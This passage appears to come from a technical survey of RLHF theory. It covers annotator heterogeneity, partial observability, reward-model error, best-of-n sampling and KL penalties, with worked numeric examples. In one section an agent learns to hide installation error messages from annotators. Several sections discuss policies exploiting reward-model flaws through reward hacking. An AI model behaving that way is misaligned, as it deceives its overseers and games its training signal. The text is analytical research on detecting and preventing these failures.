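| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Strategy C has the highest total, although it is not the best on any prompt. If C were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, its total would be 0.3, but every ranking would stay the same. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training method, there is a true reward on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited error-free rankings.

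Bradley–Terry annotators with the same β on every prompt would avoid the problem in this example, because how often they choose the worse strategy reveals how much the strategies differ in reward. If β varies between prompts in an unknown way, the reward differences on each prompt are known only up to a separate unknown scale factor, and the problem returns.

### Annotators who disagree

Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer answer A, valuing it at 1 and answer B at 0, while 40% strongly prefer B, valuing it at 10 and A at 0. The mean value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher.

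*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. In its hypothetical example, the hidden context is who is judging. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. These users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This change helps the majority slightly but does great harm to the students who need the grant.

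They prove that if annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward orders answers by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. With two answers this is a majority vote. With more, the result can contradict both the majority and the mean:

| | Value to 60% | Value to 40% | Mean value | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
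| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 70% |
| C | −1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 20% |

A has the highest mean reward and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B beats C every time, which raises B's average win rate above A's, so the reward model ranks B first. If the designer removes C from the data, the model ranks A first.

The fitted reward ranks answers by mean value if people's deviations from the mean are independent and identically distributed across answers, and a mild technical condition holds. The example with 60% and 40% breaks this assumption because opinions about B vary far more than opinions about A. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of mean values from error-free choices. In that example, if the 60% valued A at 100 instead of 1, the mean would favour A, but everyone would still make the same choices.

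Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The rate was 3.7% with only the harmlessness data and 25.1% with both. They then fitted a distribution of values for each answer and scored answers by the low end of that distribution, which penalizes answers that the two groups of annotators judge differently. This reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

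Mistakes again provide some information about the strength of preferences. If each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the 40% almost always choose B, but the 60%, whose preferences are weak, choose A only 73% of the time. A then wins 44% of comparisons, so the reward model correctly scores B higher. For β above about 1.6, the 60% make so few mistakes that A wins.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that pairwise comparisons can fail to identify the answer with the highest mean value, even with unlimited annotators who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and β, the model's multiplier on value differences, is 5. About 20% of annotators value answer A at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. In these proportions, every answer wins half its comparisons against every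 other. A's mean value is 0.20 and each other answer's is 0.08, but if each annotator makes only one comparison, the data cannot distinguish A from the others. A method can then do no better than guess, and when there are many answers, A is worth about 2.5 times as much as the expected result.

In the worst case, maximizing a single fitted reward loses more than this unavoidable factor. Gölz and colleagues show that *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy, loses no more than that factor.

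Several comparisons from each annotator could help, because they show which preferences go together. The time annotators take to decide also helps. In the model in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026), an annotator gathers noisy evidence until the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. With β = 1, someone who prefers B by 10 takes on average about a fifth as long as someone who prefers A by 1.

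Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together determine the average difference in value, even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. On data about choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, their estimate matched one that was given the true threshold, while the error in estimates from choices alone levelled off above zero. The proof requires all annotators to have the same threshold. Reading time also has to be separated from decision time, which may be hard when answers are long.

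Absolute judgements are another option. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer a normal distribution of values, with a mean and a spread. Comparisons alone cannot determine the means and spreads, because doubling all of them does not change how any two answers compare. Asking whether an answer exceeds each of two fixed standards determines both. If the standards are 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time, its mean and spread must both be 1.

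Some annotators may report the opposite of what they think. A reward model can allow for this by giving each annotator a reliability that can be negative, but then flipping the signs of the reward and all the reliabilities leaves every prediction unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) therefore needs a reliable majority and a suitable starting point for training to avoid learning the reverse of the true ranking.

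### Annotators who see only part of what happened

An annotator may also misjudge a run because they can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an agent that installs software while annotators see only a log. The agent can hide error messages, so a blank log means either that an installation failed and the agent hid the error, or that the agent never tried to install anything.

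Suppose installation works half the time. Success is worth 5, a visible failure −3, a hidden failure −4 and not trying 0. If annotators believe that 10% of blank logs hide a failure, they value a blank log at 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. A reward model fitted to their judgements gives:

| Policy | True value | Value under the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Install and log errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.3 |
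| Do not install | 0 | −0.4 |

The agent learns to hide errors. It would stop only if annotators suspected that more than 75% of blank logs hid a failure.

Suspicion can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves a blank log by default. If annotators suspect that the agent did nothing, it learns to print long logs that they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that these are the two ways to go wrong when the log depends only on what happened. Compared with a truly optimal policy that the fitted reward rejects, a policy that is optimal only for the fitted reward must make annotators overestimate its results more, give up true return to make them underestimate its results less, or both.

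A designer who knows what annotators believe can fit a reward model that accounts for those beliefs, but the data may still not determine the true reward. For example, a successful installation looks the same to annotators whether or not the agent turned off error messages. If they consider the two cases equally likely, their judgements determine only the average value of the two, which is 5 in this example. Both cases could be worth 5, or success could be worth −95 with messages on and 105 with them off. An agent trained on the second pair of values would hide its errors.

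In general, a change to the returns is invisible if it averages to zero under the annotators' beliefs for every observation. Lang and colleagues prove that the annotators' judgements determine the returns up to a constant exactly when no nonzero invisible change can come from a reward on individual states. This condition holds in the example with the long logs, because no nonzero invisible change there can be written as a sum of rewards for separate steps.

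In four settings with a simulated annotator, the standard method never found the optimal policy, while the method that used the annotator's beliefs found it in three. One of those three successes was luck, because the annotator's judgements did not determine the returns in that setting. When the judgements do determine the returns, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

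Specifying a person's beliefs about every possible run is unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs by a few features, such as whether a piece of code is valid and whether it has a security vulnerability. The return is a weighted sum of these features. The annotators' judgements determine the return if the true features of every possible run are a combination of the features that the annotators believed they saw in the runs they judged.

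For example, suppose an annotator scores a valid piece of code at 1 because they miss its vulnerability. If they never notice a vulnerability in any code, the data don't determine the weight on vulnerabilities, and the fitted weight may even be positive. If they do notice a vulnerability in another valid piece of code and score it −4, the weight must be −5, so the first piece is also worth 1 − 5 = −4. This correction works only if the designer knows that the annotator missed the first vulnerability.

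### Using the reward in a different environment

As the earlier hall example showed, a reward that is good enough in one environment may fail in another. In that example, the short route earned 10 at the charger and −20 in the stairwell, for a mean of 7 at a slip probability of 0.1. Some data, such as demonstrations by someone who knows the slip probability, depend only on this mean. A reward of −86 for reaching the charger and 844 for falling fits such data equally well, since its mean is also 7. If the slip probability rises to 0.2, the altered reward gives the short route a mean of 100, although its true mean is now 4.

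Any target would have worked in place of 100, because two unknown rewards can satisfy two equations, one for the old mean and one for the new. Skalse and colleagues prove this for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments, however small the difference. Their theorem covers all data that a designer could compute from Q-values.

Noisy comparisons of whole runs do not have this weakness, because annotators see whether each run ended at the charger or in the stairwell. Their choices show that the charger is better by 30, which rules out the altered reward. But the comparisons do not constrain the reward for transitions that never occur in training. If the robot never slips in the simulator, annotators never judge a fall, so a reward of 1,000 for falling fits the data. That reward would give the short route a mean of 109 in a building where the robot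 slips one time in ten.

A reward model that gives one number per action has a different problem. It can learn that the short route has a mean reward of 7, but this number includes the old slip probability. If better flooring reduces that probability to 0.01, the short route's true mean rises to 9.7, above the long route's 8, but a robot that maximizes the old reward still takes the long route.

Data from a second environment can remove some of this freedom, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. If the mean is 7 when the slip probability is 0.1 and 4 when it is 0.2, the only solution is 10 for the charger and −20 for the stairwell.

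## Reward-model error and the loss it permits

Suppose a chatbot answers a prompt well about half the time, for a true reward of 0.9, and gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 almost all the rest of the time. One time in a million, it gives a bad answer worth 0. A reward model fitted to judgements of these answers scores the good and mediocre ones exactly but gives the bad one a score of 1. Because the bad answer is so rare, the reward model's average error on the chatbot's answers is 0.000001. But a policy that maximizes the score always gives the bad answer, so its true reward is 0, compared with about 0.7 for the original chatbot.

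The uniform-error bound doesn't help here because the largest error is 1. Developers usually know only the average error on answers like those in the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem as distribution shift: good predictions on the training distribution do not guarantee good behaviour after optimization changes which answers the policy gives.

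### When a small average error is enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if the data give every behaviour some positive probability, a small enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. They also prove that for any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can have that error and still lead to high regret.

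The positive result follows from a short calculation when the policy gives a single answer. If every answer has a probability of at least p under the data, an average error of δ limits the error on any one answer to δ/p, and the regret to 2δ/p. For the chatbot, p is one in a million, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00000005. For longer answers, the required error is too small to achieve in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability no higher than about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

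The negative result follows from a counting argument. If a prompt has a million different bad answers, at least one of them has a probability of one in a million or less in whatever data the developers collect. Overrating that answer by 1 adds at most 0.000001 to the average error, so some reward model with an error that small will favour a bad answer.

Fluri and colleagues also show that similar failures persist when training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. With the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales, where λ is the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0.01, the chatbot gives the bad answer 4% of the time and has a true reward of 0.86, so the penalty works well. But if the reward model scores the bad answer at 1.1 instead of 1, which barely changes the average error, the chatbot gives that answer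 99.9% of the time.

The loss that reward-model error permits depends on how far the policy moves towards answers that are rare in the data. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* with a coverage coefficient C, the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the data, averaged over the policy's answers. A high C means poor coverage. A policy that always gives good answers has C = 2, because the original chatbot gives them half the time, while a policy that always gives the bad answer has C = 1,000,000.

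If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the data, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error on the policy's answers ≤ √(C × ε²).

In the example, ε² is 0.000001, so the reward model can misjudge the good policy by at most 0.0014 on average and the bad one by at most 1, which equals its actual error on that policy. A policy that maximizes the score has regret no greater than the sum of two such bounds, one for the truly best policy and one for the policy that training finds. Developers can hope that their data cover the best policy, but they have little control over the second bound.

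### Pessimism

A *pessimistic* method removes the second term by scoring each policy at the lowest value that is plausible given the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare this with the standard method, assuming Bradley–Terry annotators and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. The standard method fits the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the observed judgements most probable, and then maximizes the fitted reward. They prove that in one problem with four actions, the standard method's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every number of comparisons n above 1, while the pessimistic method's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

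Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1, and answer C is worse than B by 1. Annotators compare A with B 1,000 times but C with B only once. With β = 1, C wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood gives C the highest score the model allows, and the policy picks C, which is worse than A by 2. The expected loss is about 0.54, and more comparisons between A and B would not reduce it.

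The pessimistic method picks the option with the highest reward when each is judged by the lowest value consistent with the data. At 95% confidence, C's single win is consistent with C being 2.9 worse than B, while the 1,000 comparisons place A at least 0.88 above B. The method therefore picks A.

The general proof is short:

1. With high probability, the true reward is among those the method considers plausible. The pessimistic value of every policy is then at most its true value.
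2. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value, so its true value is at least the pessimistic value of the best policy.
3. The regret is therefore at most the gap between the true and pessimistic values of the best policy.

The remaining loss comes only from uncertainty about the best policy. Up to constants, it is bounded by √((d + log(1/δ))/n) times a factor that measures how well the comparisons cover that policy, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The same argument applies to any other policy, so if the data do not cover the best policy, the bound still limits how far the method falls short of the policies they do cover.

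The constants grow exponentially with the range of the reward, because annotators rarely make informative mistakes when the differences in reward are big. Raising the largest possible reward from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by about 870. The method also needs an explicit set of plausible rewards, which is hard to compute for a neural network, so developers have to approximate it.

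### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also use a reward model without any training, by drawing n answers from the reference policy and returning the one with the highest score. This is *best-of-n sampling*. With the chatbot it works very well at first:

| n | Probability of returning the bad answer | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
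| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

A few samples almost always include a good answer. Many more samples only raise the chance that the overrated answer is among them.

Huang and colleagues prove a bound with both effects. If n is large enough compared with the coverage coefficient C of the best policy, the regret is at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √(n × ε²),

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term falls as n grows, because the samples are more likely to include an answer as good as the best policy's. The second term rises. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, since best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, which keeps its own coverage coefficient at n or below.

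They also show that regret can grow at the rate √(n × ε²), up to logarithmic factors. For a given n, an error does the most harm on an answer with a probability of about 1/n, which appears in most batches. A reward model with mean squared error ε² can overrate that answer by ε√n. In the chatbot example, the error is on a much rarer answer, so at n = 10,000 the actual loss is about 0.009, while √(n × ε²) is 0.1.

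Choosing n to balance the two terms gives a regret of about ε^(2/3), ignoring other factors, and best-of-n cannot do better in general. The best rate for any method is proportional to ε. For any achievable coverage coefficient C of at least 16, every method has a regret of at least ¼√(C × ε²) on some problem. At ε = 0.001, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.001.

A pessimistic version of best-of-n reaches the better rate. It computes a cutoff from the sampled scores, discards answers below it, and returns one of the rest with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A parameter β sets how selective the method is. For the chatbot, the recommended β is about 0.0007, which puts the cutoff just below 0.9. The bad answer's score exceeds the cutoff by about 70 times as much as a good answer's does, but it was so rare to begin with that its final probability is 0.00014, however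 many answers the method draws.

The ideal β depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know. Mistakes in β do fairly little harm here. A β ten times too small raises the probability of the bad answer to 0.0014. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic version did not show this decline. Their guarantee is a lower bound on performance, so a run that starts above the bound can still get worse as n increases.

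*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) gets the better rate by adding random noise to the scores before picking the highest, which also protects the privacy of the annotators' data. The proof assumes that the reward model's errors are normally distributed. The chatbot's reward model has one large error on one rare answer, and the noise level the paper's formula recommends is too low to help in that case. With enough samples, the method would return the bad answer almost every time.

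### Many cheap labels and a few expert ones

All these bounds concern a reward model that is wrong about some answers. Sometimes the annotators themselves want something different from the designer, and then more of their labels only make the model copy the wrong preferences more exactly. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) study when such labels can still reduce the number of expert labels needed. In their example, student doctors provide many prescriptions and an experienced doctor provides a few.

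They give four conditions on the *proxy policy*, which is optimal for the students' preferences, and the *expert policy*, which is optimal for the experienced doctor's:

- The two policies group prompts in the same way. Two patients get the same distribution of answers from the student exactly when they get the same distribution from the expert.
- Every distribution of answers that the expert gives to some patient is one that the student gives to some patient, possibly the wrong one.
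- A list of D numbers, with D fairly small, is enough to describe each of the student's distributions, and similar lists correspond to similar distributions.
- If the student treats two patients almost alike, the expert does not treat them very differently.

Under these conditions, the expert policy equals the proxy policy with one small function inserted in the middle. The first part of the proxy policy turns a prompt into its D numbers, the inserted function corrects those numbers, and the last part turns the corrected numbers into answers. For example, the function might change numbers that represent "stress, take painkillers" into numbers that represent "order a blood test". Developers can learn the first and last parts from the cheap labels, so they need expert labels only for the correction.

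The number of expert labels in the bound grows exponentially with D. Without the cheap labels, it grows exponentially with the much larger dimension of a general description of the prompt. Both bounds give a sufficient number of labels, so comparing them does not prove that learning from experts alone must take more. The bounds are also far too large to use directly. With D = 5, a tolerance of 0.1 and the problem's other constants set to 1, even the smaller bound exceeds 10¹⁶ labels. Zhu, De Souza and colleagues also assume that the cheap labels have already revealed the shared parts exactly.

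The first condition is easy to break. In their example, the experienced doctor knows that a morning headache needs a further check and that one later in the day may not. A student who blames stress for both puts the two patients in one group, and no later correction can separate them. The authors expect the conditions to fail for annotators with no medical background.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

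Even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can be a poor choice for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies *policy gradient* methods, which raise the probability of answers with above-average scores. These methods make smaller changes when the scores are closer together, so the policy hardly changes if its likely answers have nearly equal scores, even if they are ranked correctly.

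Suppose A and B each have a probability of almost 1/2, C is very rare, and the true order is A, B, C. One reward model scores them 1, 0.99 and −1, in the correct order. Another scores them 1, −1 and 0, wrongly putting C above B. Both use the full range from −1 to 1, but the gap between A and B is 200 times larger under the second model, so training initially moves probability from B to A 200 times faster.

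Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the *reward variance* to the power −1/3, where the reward variance is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this lower bound ten times longer. In a simplified setting where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. Because the variance depends on the policy, which of two reward models works better can depend on the language model being trained.

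One experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on several proxy rewards, using a strong reward model as the true reward. One proxy kept the true ranking exactly but compressed the scores to a variance of 0.11. Five others, trained on comparisons, had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. The perfectly accurate proxy raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned proxies raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

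The advantage was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned proxies and could fall. A perfectly accurate reward model still has the right optimum, and it is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling, where no policy is trained. High variance is also not enough on its own. Among four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but it did not raise the true reward the most because the model was inaccurate.

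### What a held-out accuracy score certifies

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, the share of new pairs it ranks correctly. The chatbot's reward model misranks a pair only if the pair includes the bad answer, so its accuracy is 99.9998%. A test with 10,000 random pairs has a 98% chance of not including the bad answer, in which case the model gets a perfect score.

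The score is informative about pairs drawn in the same way as the test pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves a lower bound on this accuracy, using the fact that a model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap between the two answers is smaller than the true gap. High accuracy is therefore easier to achieve when most gaps are large and the comparisons connect the answers well. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explicitly includes the test distribution in its definition of accuracy.

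A test can also support a claim about a policy that stays close to the tested distribution. Suppose experts check 10,000 answers from the reference policy and find that the reward model overrates none of them. Then, with 95% confidence, it overrates fewer than 3 in 10,000 of that policy's answers. Best-of-n returns an overrated answer at most n times as often as the reference policy does, so at n = 16 this happens less than 0.5% of the time. The bound is uninformative at n = 10,000, where it exceeds 100%.

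The choice of test answers can reverse the ranking of reward models. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, the model trained only on comparisons from an existing dataset was right on 76% of pairs from that dataset but only 59% of pairs from the policy. The model trained only on the policy's own answers was right on 63% and 66%, respectively. Models that did well on the dataset but badly on the policy's answers worked poorly in training and tended to cause reward hacking. Accuracy is also a poor guide to the size of the possible loss or the speed of training, because it counts a narrow miss and a huge overestimate equally and doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

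### Collecting new comparisons during training

After training on the flawed score, the chatbot gives the bad answer every time. If annotators then judge its new answers, they immediately see the error that was invisible in the original data. Several theorems from 2026 cover training that repeats this cycle.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a procedure that, in each round, draws a prompt, samples two answers from the current policy, obtains a comparison between them, and refits the reward model to all comparisons so far. Under mild assumptions, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, so average regret per round approaches zero.

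A penalty for deviating from the reference policy can improve the rate. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves a bound that grows only as (log T)² when the penalty is strong and approaches √T as the penalty weakens. An earlier bound by Wu and colleagues (2025) also grows as (log T)² and needs no coverage assumption, but it contains a factor of e^(9η), where η rises as the penalty weakens. This factor is about 8,100 at η = 1 and about 66 million at η = 2.

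Total regret includes the loss from bad answers the policy tries along the way. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) instead evaluates the process only by the answer the model finally selects, which is closer to what a developer cares about at deployment.

New data can also make the reward model worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study a cycle that refits the reward model only to answers from the current policy. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and refitting on the resulting answers can reinforce them. In their small-scale tests, this reinforcement was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

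Gauthier and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. A policy's answers affect its reward directly, through their current scores, and indirectly, by changing the next reward model. Standard training ignores the indirect effect. In an extreme case, the reward model gives every answer the same score, the average true reward of the policy's answers, so standard training has nothing to learn from. But an answer with a true reward above that average would raise the next score by the difference, and adding this effect to the current score gives exactly the answer's true reward. They add an approximation of the missing term to training, and in experiments with Llama-3.2-1B it prevented the collapse.

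Developers can also look for reward-model errors before the policy exploits them. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) do this for learned simulators, whose rare errors an agent can also exploit. They train a second policy whose reward is the simulator's estimated error at each step, collect real data where that policy goes, and refit the simulator. They prove that this process converges. In continuous control tasks, it cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for the agent's decisions. They propose the same approach for reward models.

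## Penalties for moving away from the starting model

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, so developers usually penalize a language model for moving away from the reference policy, the model from which fine-tuning starts. The most common measure of how far it has moved is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(π‖π₀) = the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π,

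where π is the new policy and π₀ the reference policy. It is 0 if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Take the chatbot that gives a good answer half the time and a bad one one time in a million. A policy that gives only good answers has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. A policy that gives only the bad answer has one of log 1,000,000, or 13.8.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β now stands for the weight of the penalty. The best policy is the reweighted reference policy from the earlier chatbot example:

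π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r is the reward and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers. A short calculation proves this:

1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.
2. Substituting this for r in the objective gives, for every policy π, average reward − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).
3. Z does not depend on π, and KL(π‖π*) is never negative and equals 0 only if π is π*. So π* is the only optimum.

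The chatbot's reward model scores good answers at 0.9, mediocre ones at 0.5 and the bad one, whose true reward is 0, at 1. The best policy then changes with β as follows:

| β | KL divergence | Probability of the bad answer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.000005 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| 0.005 | 13.8 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 turns a small loss in true reward into a total one, because an error in the reward model multiplies an answer's probability by exp(error/β), before rescaling, compared with training on the true reward. An error of 1 gives a factor of e¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.01 and e²⁰⁰ at β = 0.005. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the loss, which contains this factor.

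They also show that the best policy raises the reward it maximizes by exactly β times the sum of KL(π*‖π₀) and KL(π₀‖π*). Developers can estimate this gain before training by reweighting answers from the reference policy, and about 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-n sampling came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short. The comparison covers only the reward being maximized, so if the reward model is flawed, a method that gets closer to the limit may also be better at exploiting the flaws.

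### Errors with light tails

The calculation above also limits how much the reward model's error can grow under the penalty. Since KL(π‖π*) is never negative, step 2 implies that the average of r under any policy π is at most β KL(π‖π₀) + β log Z. The same holds for any function in place of r, including the error X, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward.

Suppose X averages 0 under the reference policy, and the average of exp(tX) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t above 0. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition, and so does any bounded error for a large enough σ. Setting β = 1/t gives

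average error under π ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same argument to bound the gain in true reward.

For example, if σ is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 2, the new policy's average error is at most 0.2. If its proxy reward is 0.5 higher than the reference policy's, its true reward is at least 0.3 higher.

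The scale σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. The chatbot's error has a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the smallest σ that meets the condition is about 0.19, because the rare error is so large. At a KL divergence of 13.8, the bound is 1.0, the same as the error of a policy that always gives the bad answer. So light tails don't rule out reward hacking if the KL divergence is large.

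*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that a small KL divergence keeps the probability of hacking low only if that probability was already low under the reference policy. If the reference policy exploits an error in one answer in 1,000, a KL divergence of 0.01 keeps the new policy's rate below 1%, but a divergence of 5 allows a rate of about 80%. If the reference policy exploits an error in 30% of answers, even a divergence of 0.01 allows a rate of 37%.

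A stronger result holds if the error is also independent of the true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if both have light tails and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches 0. This is because the best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β), and under independence the second factor has no effect on the distribution of true reward. The policy therefore gets the same true reward as it would from a perfect reward model with the same β, although it ends up further from the reference policy.

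Independence is a strong assumption, but the weaker assumption that the error averages 0 at every level of true reward isn't enough. In an example from the same paper, true reward has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is exact for answers with a true reward above 1 or below −1, and makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 on those in between. The highest scores then come almost entirely from overrated answers in the middle group, so the average true reward can't grow past 1 as β approaches 0.

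### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

An error has a *heavy tail* if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. An error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ is an example. If the proxy reward has such a tail, Z is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no best policy.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then combine an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, just by giving the most overrated answers slightly more often than the starting model does. The table shows this for the 1/t³ tail. It also lists the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's answers, minus 1. That average is the coverage coefficient of Huang and colleagues.

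| Overrated by more than | Probability under the reference policy | New probability | Gain in proxy reward | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 15 | 0.02 | 10⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0001 | 150 | 0.003 | 10¹⁰ |

With a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of 0.003 would allow a gain of at most 0.08.

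The general proof works by raising the total probability of answers with errors above t to c/t, for some constant c. These answers add at least about c to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is at most c/t times log(1/P), where P is their original total probability. If the errors are heavy-tailed, log(1/P) eventually falls below any fixed multiple of t, so the KL divergence approaches 0 as t grows. For a language model, Kwa and colleagues reweight whole answers in this way and then work out the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution.

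The true reward barely changes, because nearly all of the policy's answers are the same as before. If the true reward has a light tail, its gain must approach 0 as the KL divergence does. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is catastrophic in the sense that optimization achieves nothing. The policy does harm only if the overrated answers are themselves very harmful.

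The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might still raise the true reward. They see a greater risk when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy at that limit can raise the proxy reward by making its rare hacks more extreme, and stay within the limit by hacking less often or giving up some quality in its ordinary answers. Giving up quality lowers the proxy reward less if the hacks already earn most of it.

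The problem can also arise without a KL penalty, such as when a system accepts only answers that score above some threshold. Suppose the score is the sum of the true reward and an independent error with a much heavier tail. A very high score is then almost always due to a large error, so as the threshold rises, the accepted answers increasingly have huge errors and ordinary true rewards.

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent whose rewards are capped has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

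A chi-squared penalty is another remedy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so a finite standard deviation guarantees a bound. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compares the best policies under the two penalties. With a chi-squared penalty, the best policy weights answers by how far their reward exceeds a cutoff, as the pessimistic version of best-of-n sampling does. An answer's probability therefore rises linearly with an extreme score rather than exponentially.

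### The tails of real reward models

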